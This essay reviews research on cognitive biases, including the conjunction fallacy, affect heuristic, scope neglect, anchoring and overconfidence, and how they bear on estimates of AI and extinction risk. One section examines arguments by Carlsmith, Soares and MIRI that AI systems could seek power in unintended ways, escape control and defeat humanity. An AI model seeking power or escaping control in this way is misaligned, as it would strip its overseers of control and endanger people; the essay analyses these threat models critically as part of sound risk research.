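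Tversky and Kahneman had already tested this. When they showed 142 students only the two statements and asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. They then added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to "Linda is a bank teller" and had 75 students rate the probability of each statement. The share who made the mistake fell to 57 per cent. Misreading may account for some of the difference, but the new wording also mentions feminism, which makes the statement sound more like Linda.

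Loosemore had a better objection to experiments like the one on US–Soviet relations. In a similar experiment, one group of students estimated the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America in 1983, giving an average of 2.2 per cent. A second group was asked about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave an average of 3.1 per cent. Loosemore suggested that the first group might never have thought of earthquakes, which the extra detail brought to the second group's attention.

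The two averages cannot both be right, but the one for the flood alone may be further from the truth. If so, the correct response to the story is to raise the estimate for floods in general. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A detailed account of a disaster may therefore help evaluators if they then ask how likely the outcome is by any route.

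Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, proposed that people misunderstand the word "probable". In everyday speech it can mean "plausible" or "believable", and listeners assume that whatever a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's life story isn't needed to give a mathematical probability, so people infer that the question is about something else. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom made the usual error, and asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical.

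In a second study, some people first judged how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description. Of these people, 59 per cent then made the error in the probability question, compared with 88 per cent of those who went straight to that question. Among people who thought aloud as they answered, the corresponding rates were 27 and 82 per cent. In a third study, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, or both, and none of them made the error.

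These are large effects in small samples, and they show that wording matters a great deal. But a different meaning of "probable" cannot explain the bets on the die, where nobody used the word. The error can also still do harm when it comes from a different meaning, because an official who takes a "probable" attack to be one that makes a believable story, and spends money on that basis, misallocates it.

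Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked people how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a category, and showed each person only one of the categories being compared. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman expected it to remain. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table shows the average answers.

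| Experiment | Unrelated categories also shown | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's phrase removed the error only in the second experiment. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman accepted that people can overcome representativeness under some conditions. The replication followed the design of the second experiment, so it should have favoured Hertwig, but both phrases roughly doubled the estimate. The data for Linda favoured "no difference between the phrases" over Hertwig's explanation by about 13 to 1.

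But the replication failed with a second character, James, a rebellious young man from a family of artists. People estimated how many of 100 people like him were Republicans, and how many were both Republicans and artists. In the replication, the average answers were 18 for Republicans and 15 or 16 for both, so on average people made no error. Chandrashekar and colleagues noted that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist, and more likely to be a Republican than Linda was to be a bank teller. The error seems to require a sharp contrast, in which a detail that fits well makes up for an outcome that fits badly. Stories about unprecedented disasters often have this form, though neither study retested forecasts.

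It is also unclear whether money reduces the error. Real payoffs made no difference in the die experiment. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) cites one later study in which payment reduced the error, and another in which neither payment nor feedback helped unless the experimenters simplified the problem. Overall, the evidence supports the view that the error is real, but its size varies a lot with the question. The evidence does not support Yudkowsky's suggestion that the critics' alternative explanations had all failed.

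### Is AI catastrophe a long conjunction?

A sceptic can use the conjunction rule to argue against predictions of AI catastrophe, which seem to depend on a chain of many events. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

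| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
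| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 per cent, although none of them is below 40 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky has warned against arguments of this form, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages an event seems to require, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that even slight underestimates compound when there are enough stages. If six stages each have a true probability of 95 per cent, all six will happen 74 per cent of the time, but someone who puts each at 85 per cent will get 38 per cent.

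The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump won. One surprise does not prove that a forecast was bad, but the method was flawed because it gave him the same chance at every stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it was at the first.

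Multiplication itself is not the problem. The formula

p(A and B and C) = p(A) × p(B, given A) × p(C, given A and B)

is always true. The errors come from what people put into it. They may forget to assume the earlier stages, avoid numbers close to 100 per cent, or treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Carlsmith did assume the earlier premises at each step, so his argument does not make the first mistake on its face. A critic would have to show that some of his numbers were too low, or that catastrophe could come about without one of the premises.

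How someone splits a question can change their answer, even if they have no view about AI. Suppose an evaluator knows little about the subject and gives 70 per cent to anything that sounds fairly likely. Asked whether four things needed for a catastrophe will all happen, the evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Asked instead whether four things needed for survival will all happen, the evaluator puts the chance of survival at 24 per cent, which makes the chance of catastrophe 76 per cent. Splitting the question both ways is a useful check, because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100 per cent.

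In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the lifetimes of people now alive at over 90 per cent. He argued that survival needs many things to go right: researchers must solve the technical problem of making AI safe in time, whichever organisation builds AGI first must tell real solutions from fake ones and keep the technology from spreading, and no government may interfere in a way that prevents a rescue. If failure on any one of these points is enough for ruin, then ruin is disjunctive and survival is a conjunction of many events.

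Soares anticipated the reply that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others, and that a very good solution to one could make another unnecessary. The correlation can matter a great deal. Suppose that there is an even chance that the world is competent, in which case each of four conditions has a 95 per cent chance of being met. Otherwise each has a 45 per cent chance. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, as in the earlier example, but the chance of meeting all four is

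½ × 0.95⁴ + ½ × 0.45⁴ ≈ 43 per cent

instead of 24. Soares remained pessimistic because he thought the world was clearly not competent, and he cited the US government's response to COVID-19. So his estimate depends much more on this one judgement than on how many conditions he lists.

In the comments, a reader who posts as titotal also objected that Soares had not listed an assumption his conclusion needs, that an early AI that went rogue would defeat humanity. If people might be able to stop such an AI, humanity could survive even after failing on several of his conditions. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) defends part of this assumption with another disjunction. It argues that an AI that could do science and engineering might quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as its speed or mathematical ability. The step from outperforming humans at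 science to defeating them needs its own argument.

Listing alternatives can also inflate a probability estimate. If ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster each have a 1 per cent chance, the total is 10 per cent. Someone who gives each route 5 per cent, because 1 per cent feels overconfident, will get 50 per cent. The routes may share an assumption, so a single objection counts against all of them.

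Yudkowsky relied on a disjunction in a 2008 blog debate with Hanson about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In a post called *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, he argued that this could happen in several ways, so his conclusion did not depend on any one of them. Hanson thought that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread between competitors before anyone gets far ahead. If Hanson was right about AI, that pattern would block most of Yudkowsky's routes at once, however many there were.

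## The affect heuristic and scope neglect

Counting the routes to a disaster is slow, and people often go by how they feel about a technology instead. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) uses "affect" to mean a quick, automatic feeling that something is good or bad. People who use the affect heuristic answer several questions based on this one feeling. If they like nuclear power, they judge it useful and safe, and if they dislike it, they judge it useless and dangerous.

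The affect heuristic can therefore distort judgments of how likely a risk is. It may also distort judgments of how much a risk matters by contributing to scope neglect, the tendency to value a problem almost the same however many lives are at stake.

### One feeling, two judgements

In surveys, the riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they think it is. For example, they rate alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics as low in risk and high in benefit. Actual risk and benefit should rise together to some extent, because people seldom tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested whether a single feeling drives both ratings.

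In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Some had about five seconds for each rating and the others had as long as they liked. People with less time to think should rely more on feeling. For each item, the researchers correlated the students' risk and benefit ratings. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

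Yudkowsky reported that time pressure "greatly increased" the inverse relationship. That is true of these figures, but Finucane and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each student across 21 of the items, leaving out two extreme ones. These correlations averaged −0.45 and −0.33, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits, and presented them as either high or low. A text about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered the average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though it covered only risks.

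Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the change in the rating that a text addressed correlated at −0.75 with the change in the other rating. This correlation is between group averages, and individual students were much less consistent. Only half of the attempts to change a rating worked. When one did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent.

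Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, using the original texts. The correlations were even stronger, at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The table shows how much the other rating changed on average, on the same ten-point scale.

| Content of the text | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
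|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Reading that a technology has few benefits did not make people think it riskier. In the original data, two of the three low-benefit texts also did not raise the rating of risk, so Yudkowsky was wrong to say that the information had the inverse effect "in each case". Efendic and colleagues suggested that news of low benefits may arouse too little feeling to affect how people judge risk. Alternatively, people may have realised that a technology with few benefits would probably not be in use if it were also very dangerous.

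The replication gives good evidence that information about risk changes judgements of benefit, and that information about high benefits changes judgements of risk. Efendic and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show that a feeling connects them. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Others may be judging net benefit, which is higher for a safer power station. Efendic and colleagues also mention a 2006 experiment by Keller and colleagues, in which photographs of flooded houses made people think a risk was greater. But the photographs also make floods easier to recall, so the result could be due to availability.

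For someone reading a risk assessment, the affect heuristic's effect on estimates matters more than its cause. Evidence that a technology would cure diseases has no direct bearing on whether it could escape control, but it may still lower an evaluator's estimate of that danger.

### Unfamiliar stocks and unfamiliar technologies

Familiarity with the subject seems to weaken the effect. In *Judging Risk and Return of Financial Assets*, Ganzach found that when analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, they expected high returns from the ones they considered safe and low returns from the ones they considered risky. They seemed to be judging only whether each stock was good or bad. When they judged familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones. Economic theory predicts this because buyers pay more for safe stocks, which lowers the return. The analysts presumably knew the theory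 in both cases but applied it only to familiar stocks.

People usually know little about technologies that do not exist yet, so Yudkowsky expected them to judge these technologies the way the analysts judged unfamiliar stocks. He gave himself as an example. When he first thought about the subject, he expected less benefit from biotechnology than from nanotechnology, and worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology. He expected the most benefit from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in more detail, he still ranked the benefits in much the same order but reversed his ranking of the dangers, because the technologies he expected to bring the most benefit now seemed the hardest to make safe.

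This is one man's recollection, which he told to illustrate a bias he already believed in. His change of view does not prove that his later view was better, since "the more powerful, the more dangerous" can also be a mental shortcut. His early optimism fits the affect heuristic well, but the heuristic can equally lead someone who dislikes AI to exaggerate its risks.

### When 147 lives seem worth more than 150

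The affect heuristic can also distort how much people value saving lives. In a study by Slovic and colleagues (2002) that Yudkowsky described, people rated their support for buying new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. One group read that the equipment would save 150 lives and gave it an average of 10.4. Another group read that it would save 98 per cent of 150 lives, which is 147, and gave it an average of 13.6. Even saving 85 per cent of 150 lives, or about 128, got more support than saving all 150.

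The researchers proposed that 150 lives is hard to evaluate on its own. Saving lives is good, but people have no obvious standard for whether 150 is a lot. A figure of 98 per cent, however, is clearly close to the best possible result, so it produces a stronger good feeling. Anyone who saw both versions together would be very unlikely to prefer the one that saved fewer lives, but each group saw only one, as an official usually does when reviewing a single proposal.

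### Paying for birds and clean water

In the best-known study of scope neglect, Desvousges and colleagues (1993) told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would pay to cover the ponds with nets. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which is 4 cents per bird for the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent for the third.

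Yudkowsky listed several similar results. People in Toronto would pay only a little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one part of the province. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one.

The number of human lives at stake can have just as little effect. Baron and Greene (1996) multiplied the number of lives saved by ten and found no change in what people would pay. Carson and Mitchell (1995) asked people what they would pay to remove a risk from chlorinated drinking water. According to Yudkowsky, the stated risk varied from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600. The amount people would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of about four.

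One way to describe this is to suppose that payment rises in proportion to some power *b* of the risk. If *b* is 1, doubling the risk doubles the payment, and if *b* is 0, the risk makes no difference. The drinking-water figures give

*b* = ln(15.23 ÷ 3.78) ÷ ln(2.43 ÷ 0.004) ≈ 1.39 ÷ 6.41 ≈ 0.22

With this exponent, people would pay about two-thirds more to avoid a risk ten times as large. Comparing the smallest and largest numbers of birds gives an exponent of only about 0.02.

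The two data points fit a logarithmic rule as well as a power law, so they cannot show which one payment follows. Under the logarithmic rule, every tenfold rise in risk adds a fixed sum, here about $4.10. Yudkowsky preferred this rule, citing a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues which suggested that people perceive deaths logarithmically. Under either rule, a rise from 10 million deaths to 100 million would increase people's concern by much less than the tenfold increase in harm.

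In the drinking-water study, the researchers varied people's chance of dying but told them what it was, so nobody had to estimate the probability. Any error lay in how much the stated risk mattered to them.

The studies also show only that people's answers are out of proportion to one another, not which answer is wrong. Perhaps $88 is too little for 200,000 birds, or $80 is far too much for 2,000. Scope neglect therefore implies that people give large risks too little weight compared with small ones, but it does not show whether they worry too little about large risks in absolute terms.

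### Why the number makes so little difference

Kahneman and colleagues (1999) explained scope neglect by the image that a question brings to mind. People reading about the oil ponds probably picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and their answer depends on how they feel about that bird, which ties scope neglect to the affect heuristic. The image is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. The number may add a little emotion, but it does not multiply the emotion from the image.

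Two other explanations are about what people think they are buying. Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) suggested that people pay for moral satisfaction. They give enough to feel good about themselves, and that amount depends on the giver rather than the birds. Harrison (1992), in a critique of their paper, suggested that people have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it for any environmental cause they are asked about.

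All three explanations predict much the same answers to the bird question, but other comparisons could distinguish between them. If the image matters most, people should give less when the animal is hard to picture or pity. If people have a fixed sum for the environment, they should offer about as much for a dull environmental cause as for a moving one, and much less for the second cause in a list than for the first. The explanations also imply different remedies, because a charity could change the image in its appeal more easily than the amount people set aside for good causes.

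Economists use surveys of this kind, a method called contingent valuation, to price things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean lakes and wild birds. Critics of the method argue that if people offer the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, their answers express an attitude and do not measure value. Defenders, including Richard Carson of the drinking-water study, blame poorly designed surveys. They argue that people take the numbers more seriously when a survey describes a specific and believable programme, makes clear that they would have to pay for it, and asks whether they would pay a stated price.

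The two sides are partly applying different tests. One is whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, which participants in the drinking-water study easily pass. The other is whether the increase is large enough, and the right amount is much harder to determine. To be strictly proportional, someone who offers $3.78 to avoid the smallest risk would have to offer about $2,300 to avoid the largest, which many households could not afford. People may also reasonably care less about the fifty-seventh wilderness area than about the first.

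These defences are weaker when human lives are at stake. The last person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first, so each additional death does as much harm. A limited household budget also does little to justify insensitivity to scope in a government, which can spend far more on one risk than on another. But it is uncertain how insensitive people are to the number of lives, since willingness to pay did not change at all in Baron and Greene's study and rose about fourfold in Carson and Mitchell's. Applying an exponent from one study of drinking water to the end of the world would be rash.

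### A "separate magisterium"

Yudkowsky thought that, beyond scope neglect, people think differently about the largest catastrophes. The worst disasters in recorded history have killed tens of millions: 25 to 50 million in the influenza pandemic of 1918, and 60 million in the Second World War. When people hear about 500 million deaths, or about human extinction, he thought, they move into a "separate magisterium", where they think as they would about myths or films. People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive, and those who would be outraged by a plan to destroy Britain or Paris calmly discuss extinction, which would destroy both.

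Yudkowsky's observation goes beyond the bird study. Under scope neglect, people's concern grows too little as the number at stake grows, but he described people who stop regarding the deaths as bad at all. He presented it as anecdotal because he knew of no experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

Surveys now give some idea of how common this attitude is. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within about a century would be good or bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent said bad, 7 to 9 per cent said good, and 21 to 27 per cent said neither. Those who said neither fit Yudkowsky's description better than those who said good, but showing a change in their thinking would require asking the same people about a smaller disaster, which Coleman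 and colleagues did not do.

### How much worse is extinction than near-extinction?

The first experiments on how bad the public thinks extinction would be came 11 years after the biases chapter. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

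With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should therefore say the first difference is greater. Parfit thought the second was greater, because only extinction also prevents all future generations. Schubert and colleagues described people who agreed with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

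They asked five versions of the question, each to a different group. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
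| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if humanity survives it will have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterility versions were meant to draw less attention to the immediate suffering, and the last two to draw more attention to the future. All four produced a higher share than the basic question, though the increase for sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences.

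Most people gave the answer that follows from counting deaths correctly, so their answers are not an example of scope neglect, although they can look like one. They differed from Parfit over whether lives that never begin should count as a loss, which philosophers also dispute. The reminder shows that many people had not been thinking about the future, but it also hinted at the answer the researchers might have in mind. The version with a happy future changed the facts of the case, so people who answered it differently were not correcting a mistake.

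The researchers put the same question to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the basic version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. That view may be why they took up the cause, or they may have learned it from others who work on it. Either way, they may disagree with the general public about how much to spend on preventing extinction for reasons unrelated to its probability.

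### High probability, modest priority

Coleman and colleagues tested this possibility by asking about probability and priority separately. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 per cent among American respondents and 15 per cent among Chinese respondents. These figures are high, and comparable to the median of 6 per cent in a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. They also support the suspicion that having no past extinction to recall mainly keeps people from thinking about the risk, and does less to lower the estimates they give when asked.

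Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. They also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue. In another sample, 63 per cent had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, but that question mentioned no competing issues, so respondents did not have to weigh extinction against them.

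Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. A high threshold is not necessarily a mistake, because how much society should spend on a risk depends partly on how far the spending would reduce it, and some people may doubt that anyone knows what to do. But with eight billion people alive, a 30 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, which is a lot to require before giving it top priority.

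The researchers then tried to lower the threshold. In a sample of 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely a risk to everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. This made the much larger stakes of extinction easier to see. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5 per cent in this group and 20 per cent in the other, so the comparison evidently made people more sensitive to scope. But when participants had to divide limited resources between extinction and five other issues, the two groups gave extinction about the same priority.

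In the last experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its consequences. Most passed the practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method in the rest of the survey. The trained participants chose about the same threshold for extinction as the untrained participants, and gave extinction the same priority. Coleman and colleagues suggested that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, or that people did not know how to apply the lesson to extinction.

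The percentages may also mean less than they seem to. In an earlier study, which worded the question differently, only 3 per cent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, though it was meant to teach people how to weigh a risk and contained no new evidence about how likely extinction is. One of its examples was an unlikely volcanic eruption, which may have led people to think of lower numbers.

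## Anchoring and overconfidence in expert estimates

The volcano example may have worked through anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number just considered, even if that number is irrelevant. Yudkowsky opened the biases chapter with an imaginary expert who anchors on his own number.

The expert has spent 30 years studying Substance P, an explosive that could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal set it off. An interviewer asks how strong the signal would have to be, and the expert says probably around 4,000 terawatts. Asked for a range that is 98 per cent certain to contain the true figure, he says he is 99 per cent sure that the threshold is above 500 terawatts and 99 per cent sure that it is below 80,000. When the interviewer asks whether 10 terawatts could be enough, he says that is impossible.

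The order of the questions causes the problem. After saying 4,000, the expert works downwards until the numbers start to sound improbable, then does the same upwards. People who adjust in this way tend to stop too early, so both bounds end up too close to the first guess. An official who relied on the lower bound might allow 100-terawatt transmitters without hesitation. An interviewer could try to avoid this bias by asking about the extremes first and the best guess last.

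According to Yudkowsky, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early and influential assessment of nuclear power's risks, questioned its experts in the same order. But he cited no experiment that compared the two orders, so he inferred his diagnosis from research on anchoring in other settings.

### The wheel of fortune

In the most famous of these experiments, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the number 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65. (The biases chapter gives the low number as 15, but it was 10 in the original article.) The number influenced the estimates even though the subjects could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the United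 Nations, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Absurd anchors can influence estimates as much as sensible ones. Yudkowsky described a 1997 study by Strack and Mussweiler in which people estimated the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States. Considering the year 1215 or 1992 beforehand influenced their answers as much as considering 1905 or 1939. In other studies, anchors influenced people more when they had to answer quickly or keep a string of words in mind, and those who had been influenced usually denied it.

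Anchoring has replicated better than most of the effects in the catalogue. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated classic experiments in dozens of laboratories, found strong anchoring on questions such as the height of Mount Everest. However, the researchers told participants that the mountain was higher than one figure or lower than another, which participants could reasonably have taken as hints. The results therefore confirm that numbers in a question influence the answer, but they are weaker evidence about numbers that people know to be random.

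A weaker example in Yudkowsky's chapter is a 1998 study by Brian Wansink and colleagues, which reported that a supermarket sign saying "Limit 12 per customer" led shoppers to buy more cans of soup. In 2018 Cornell University, where Wansink then worked, found that he had committed academic misconduct in his research, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted many of his papers. The soup result may still be correct, but it needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. It is also the only source the chapter cites for the claim that anchoring is just as strong outside the laboratory. Even if the result is sound, it may not show that an irrelevant number affected shoppers, because they may have taken the limit as a sign that the soup was a bargain.

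Experts who assess a risk usually start from a published estimate or their own earlier one, rather than a random number. Staying close to a figure that someone competent worked out can be sensible. It becomes a problem when the first figure was a guess, because later estimates close to it look like independent support.

### How often are confident people right?

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person makes 100 statements and is 70 per cent sure of each, about 70 of them will be true. If the same person answers 100 questions with ranges they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value should fall outside the range about twice.

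Alpert and Raiffa asked for such ranges on quantities like the number of eggs produced in the United States each year. Yudkowsky reported that 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside the ranges, when about 20 should have done. Other groups did little better when the researchers asked for more caution:

| What the researchers asked for | True values outside the range |
|---|---|
| Bounds with 98 per cent confidence | 42.6% |
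| Bounds with 99.9 per cent confidence | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" values | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | 38% |

By a rough calculation, the ranges needed to be about 2.9 times as wide. This assumes that people's errors follow a normal distribution centred on their best guess. A 98 per cent range should then extend 2.33 standard deviations either way, but a range that misses 42.6 per cent of the time extends only 0.80.

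Training reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Alpert and Raiffa scored a new group on one set of questions, explained calibration to them at length, told them about the earlier results and gave them a second set. The share of true values outside their 98 per cent ranges fell from 34 to 19 per cent. On the same assumption, their ranges were too narrow by a factor of 2.4 before the training and 1.8 afterwards. The training worked better than brief warnings did against hindsight bias, perhaps because people saw their own scores.

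Specialists have also been overconfident. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range with a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same embankment, so one misleading feature of the clay could have caused all seven errors. The result therefore shows that experts can all be wrong about the same problem, but it is weaker evidence of how often experts are wrong.

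Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) compared doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia with the diagnoses of 1,531 patients with a cough. The doctors gave the patients they rated most likely to have pneumonia an average probability of 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. The doctors may have leaned towards pneumonia because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. If so, their estimates reflected how much the illness mattered as well as how likely it was, which could easily happen with estimates of a global catastrophe too.

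### The planning fallacy

People are also overconfident about their own projects, which they tend to finish later than they expect. This is called the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students nearing the end of their honours theses to predict when they would submit them, and when they would submit them if everything went as badly as possible. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted and seven more than their worst-case prediction.

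In a second study, students gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13, 19 and 45 per cent had finished by those dates. One reason may be that people imagine the work going to plan. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that people's realistic predictions were indistinguishable from their best-case ones.

The planning fallacy suggests that engineers will underestimate how long it takes to build a powerful technology and to make it safe. Delays in building the technology reduce the danger by leaving more time for safety work, while delays in the safety work increase it by leaving the technology unprotected for longer. Which effect is larger depends on the technology.

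### Is some of the overconfidence an illusion?

Critics have argued that the way researchers measure calibration exaggerates overconfidence. Someone might have an 80 per cent chance of being right on every question, while her stated confidence varies at random between 65, 80 and 95 per cent. Her average confidence is right, but a researcher who looks only at the answers she gave with 95 per cent confidence will find that 80 per cent of them are correct, and may call her overconfident. This is regression to the mean, which is also a rival explanation for people's errors about causes of death.

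Researchers can also make people appear overconfident by choosing misleading questions. In a follow-up to the causes-of-death study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people which of two causes was more common and what the odds were that they had chosen correctly. About 30 per cent gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was more common. A quiz full of such pairs would make almost anyone appear overconfident, while a random sample of questions might not.

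Neither objection overturns the main findings. Alpert and Raiffa counted every range, not just the most confident answers, and nobody chose the students' thesis deadlines to trick them. In the causes-of-death data, random wavering should also have made people underconfident at low odds, but they were about right there and overconfident only at high odds. The objections do give good reason to doubt the exact size of the error, especially in general-knowledge quizzes.

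In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence, which are overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. A person can make one of these errors without the others. On hard tasks, for example, people often overestimate their own score but think that others did even better. The students who missed their deadlines overestimated how fast they would work, while the people who estimated egg production were too sure of their numbers. Being too sure of one's beliefs matters most for expert estimates of risk, because a range that is too narrow may leave out high values, low values or both.

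### What "a million to one" is worth

The follow-up study also shows what happens to accuracy as confidence becomes extreme.

| Stated odds of being right | Accuracy if well calibrated | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | At least 99.9999% | 90% |

People who claimed odds of a million to one should have claimed 9 to 1. Yudkowsky was somewhat more lenient with experts. He proposed that when an expert puts a probability at "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. He added that this was not an exact conversion, and he did not say where the 20 came from.

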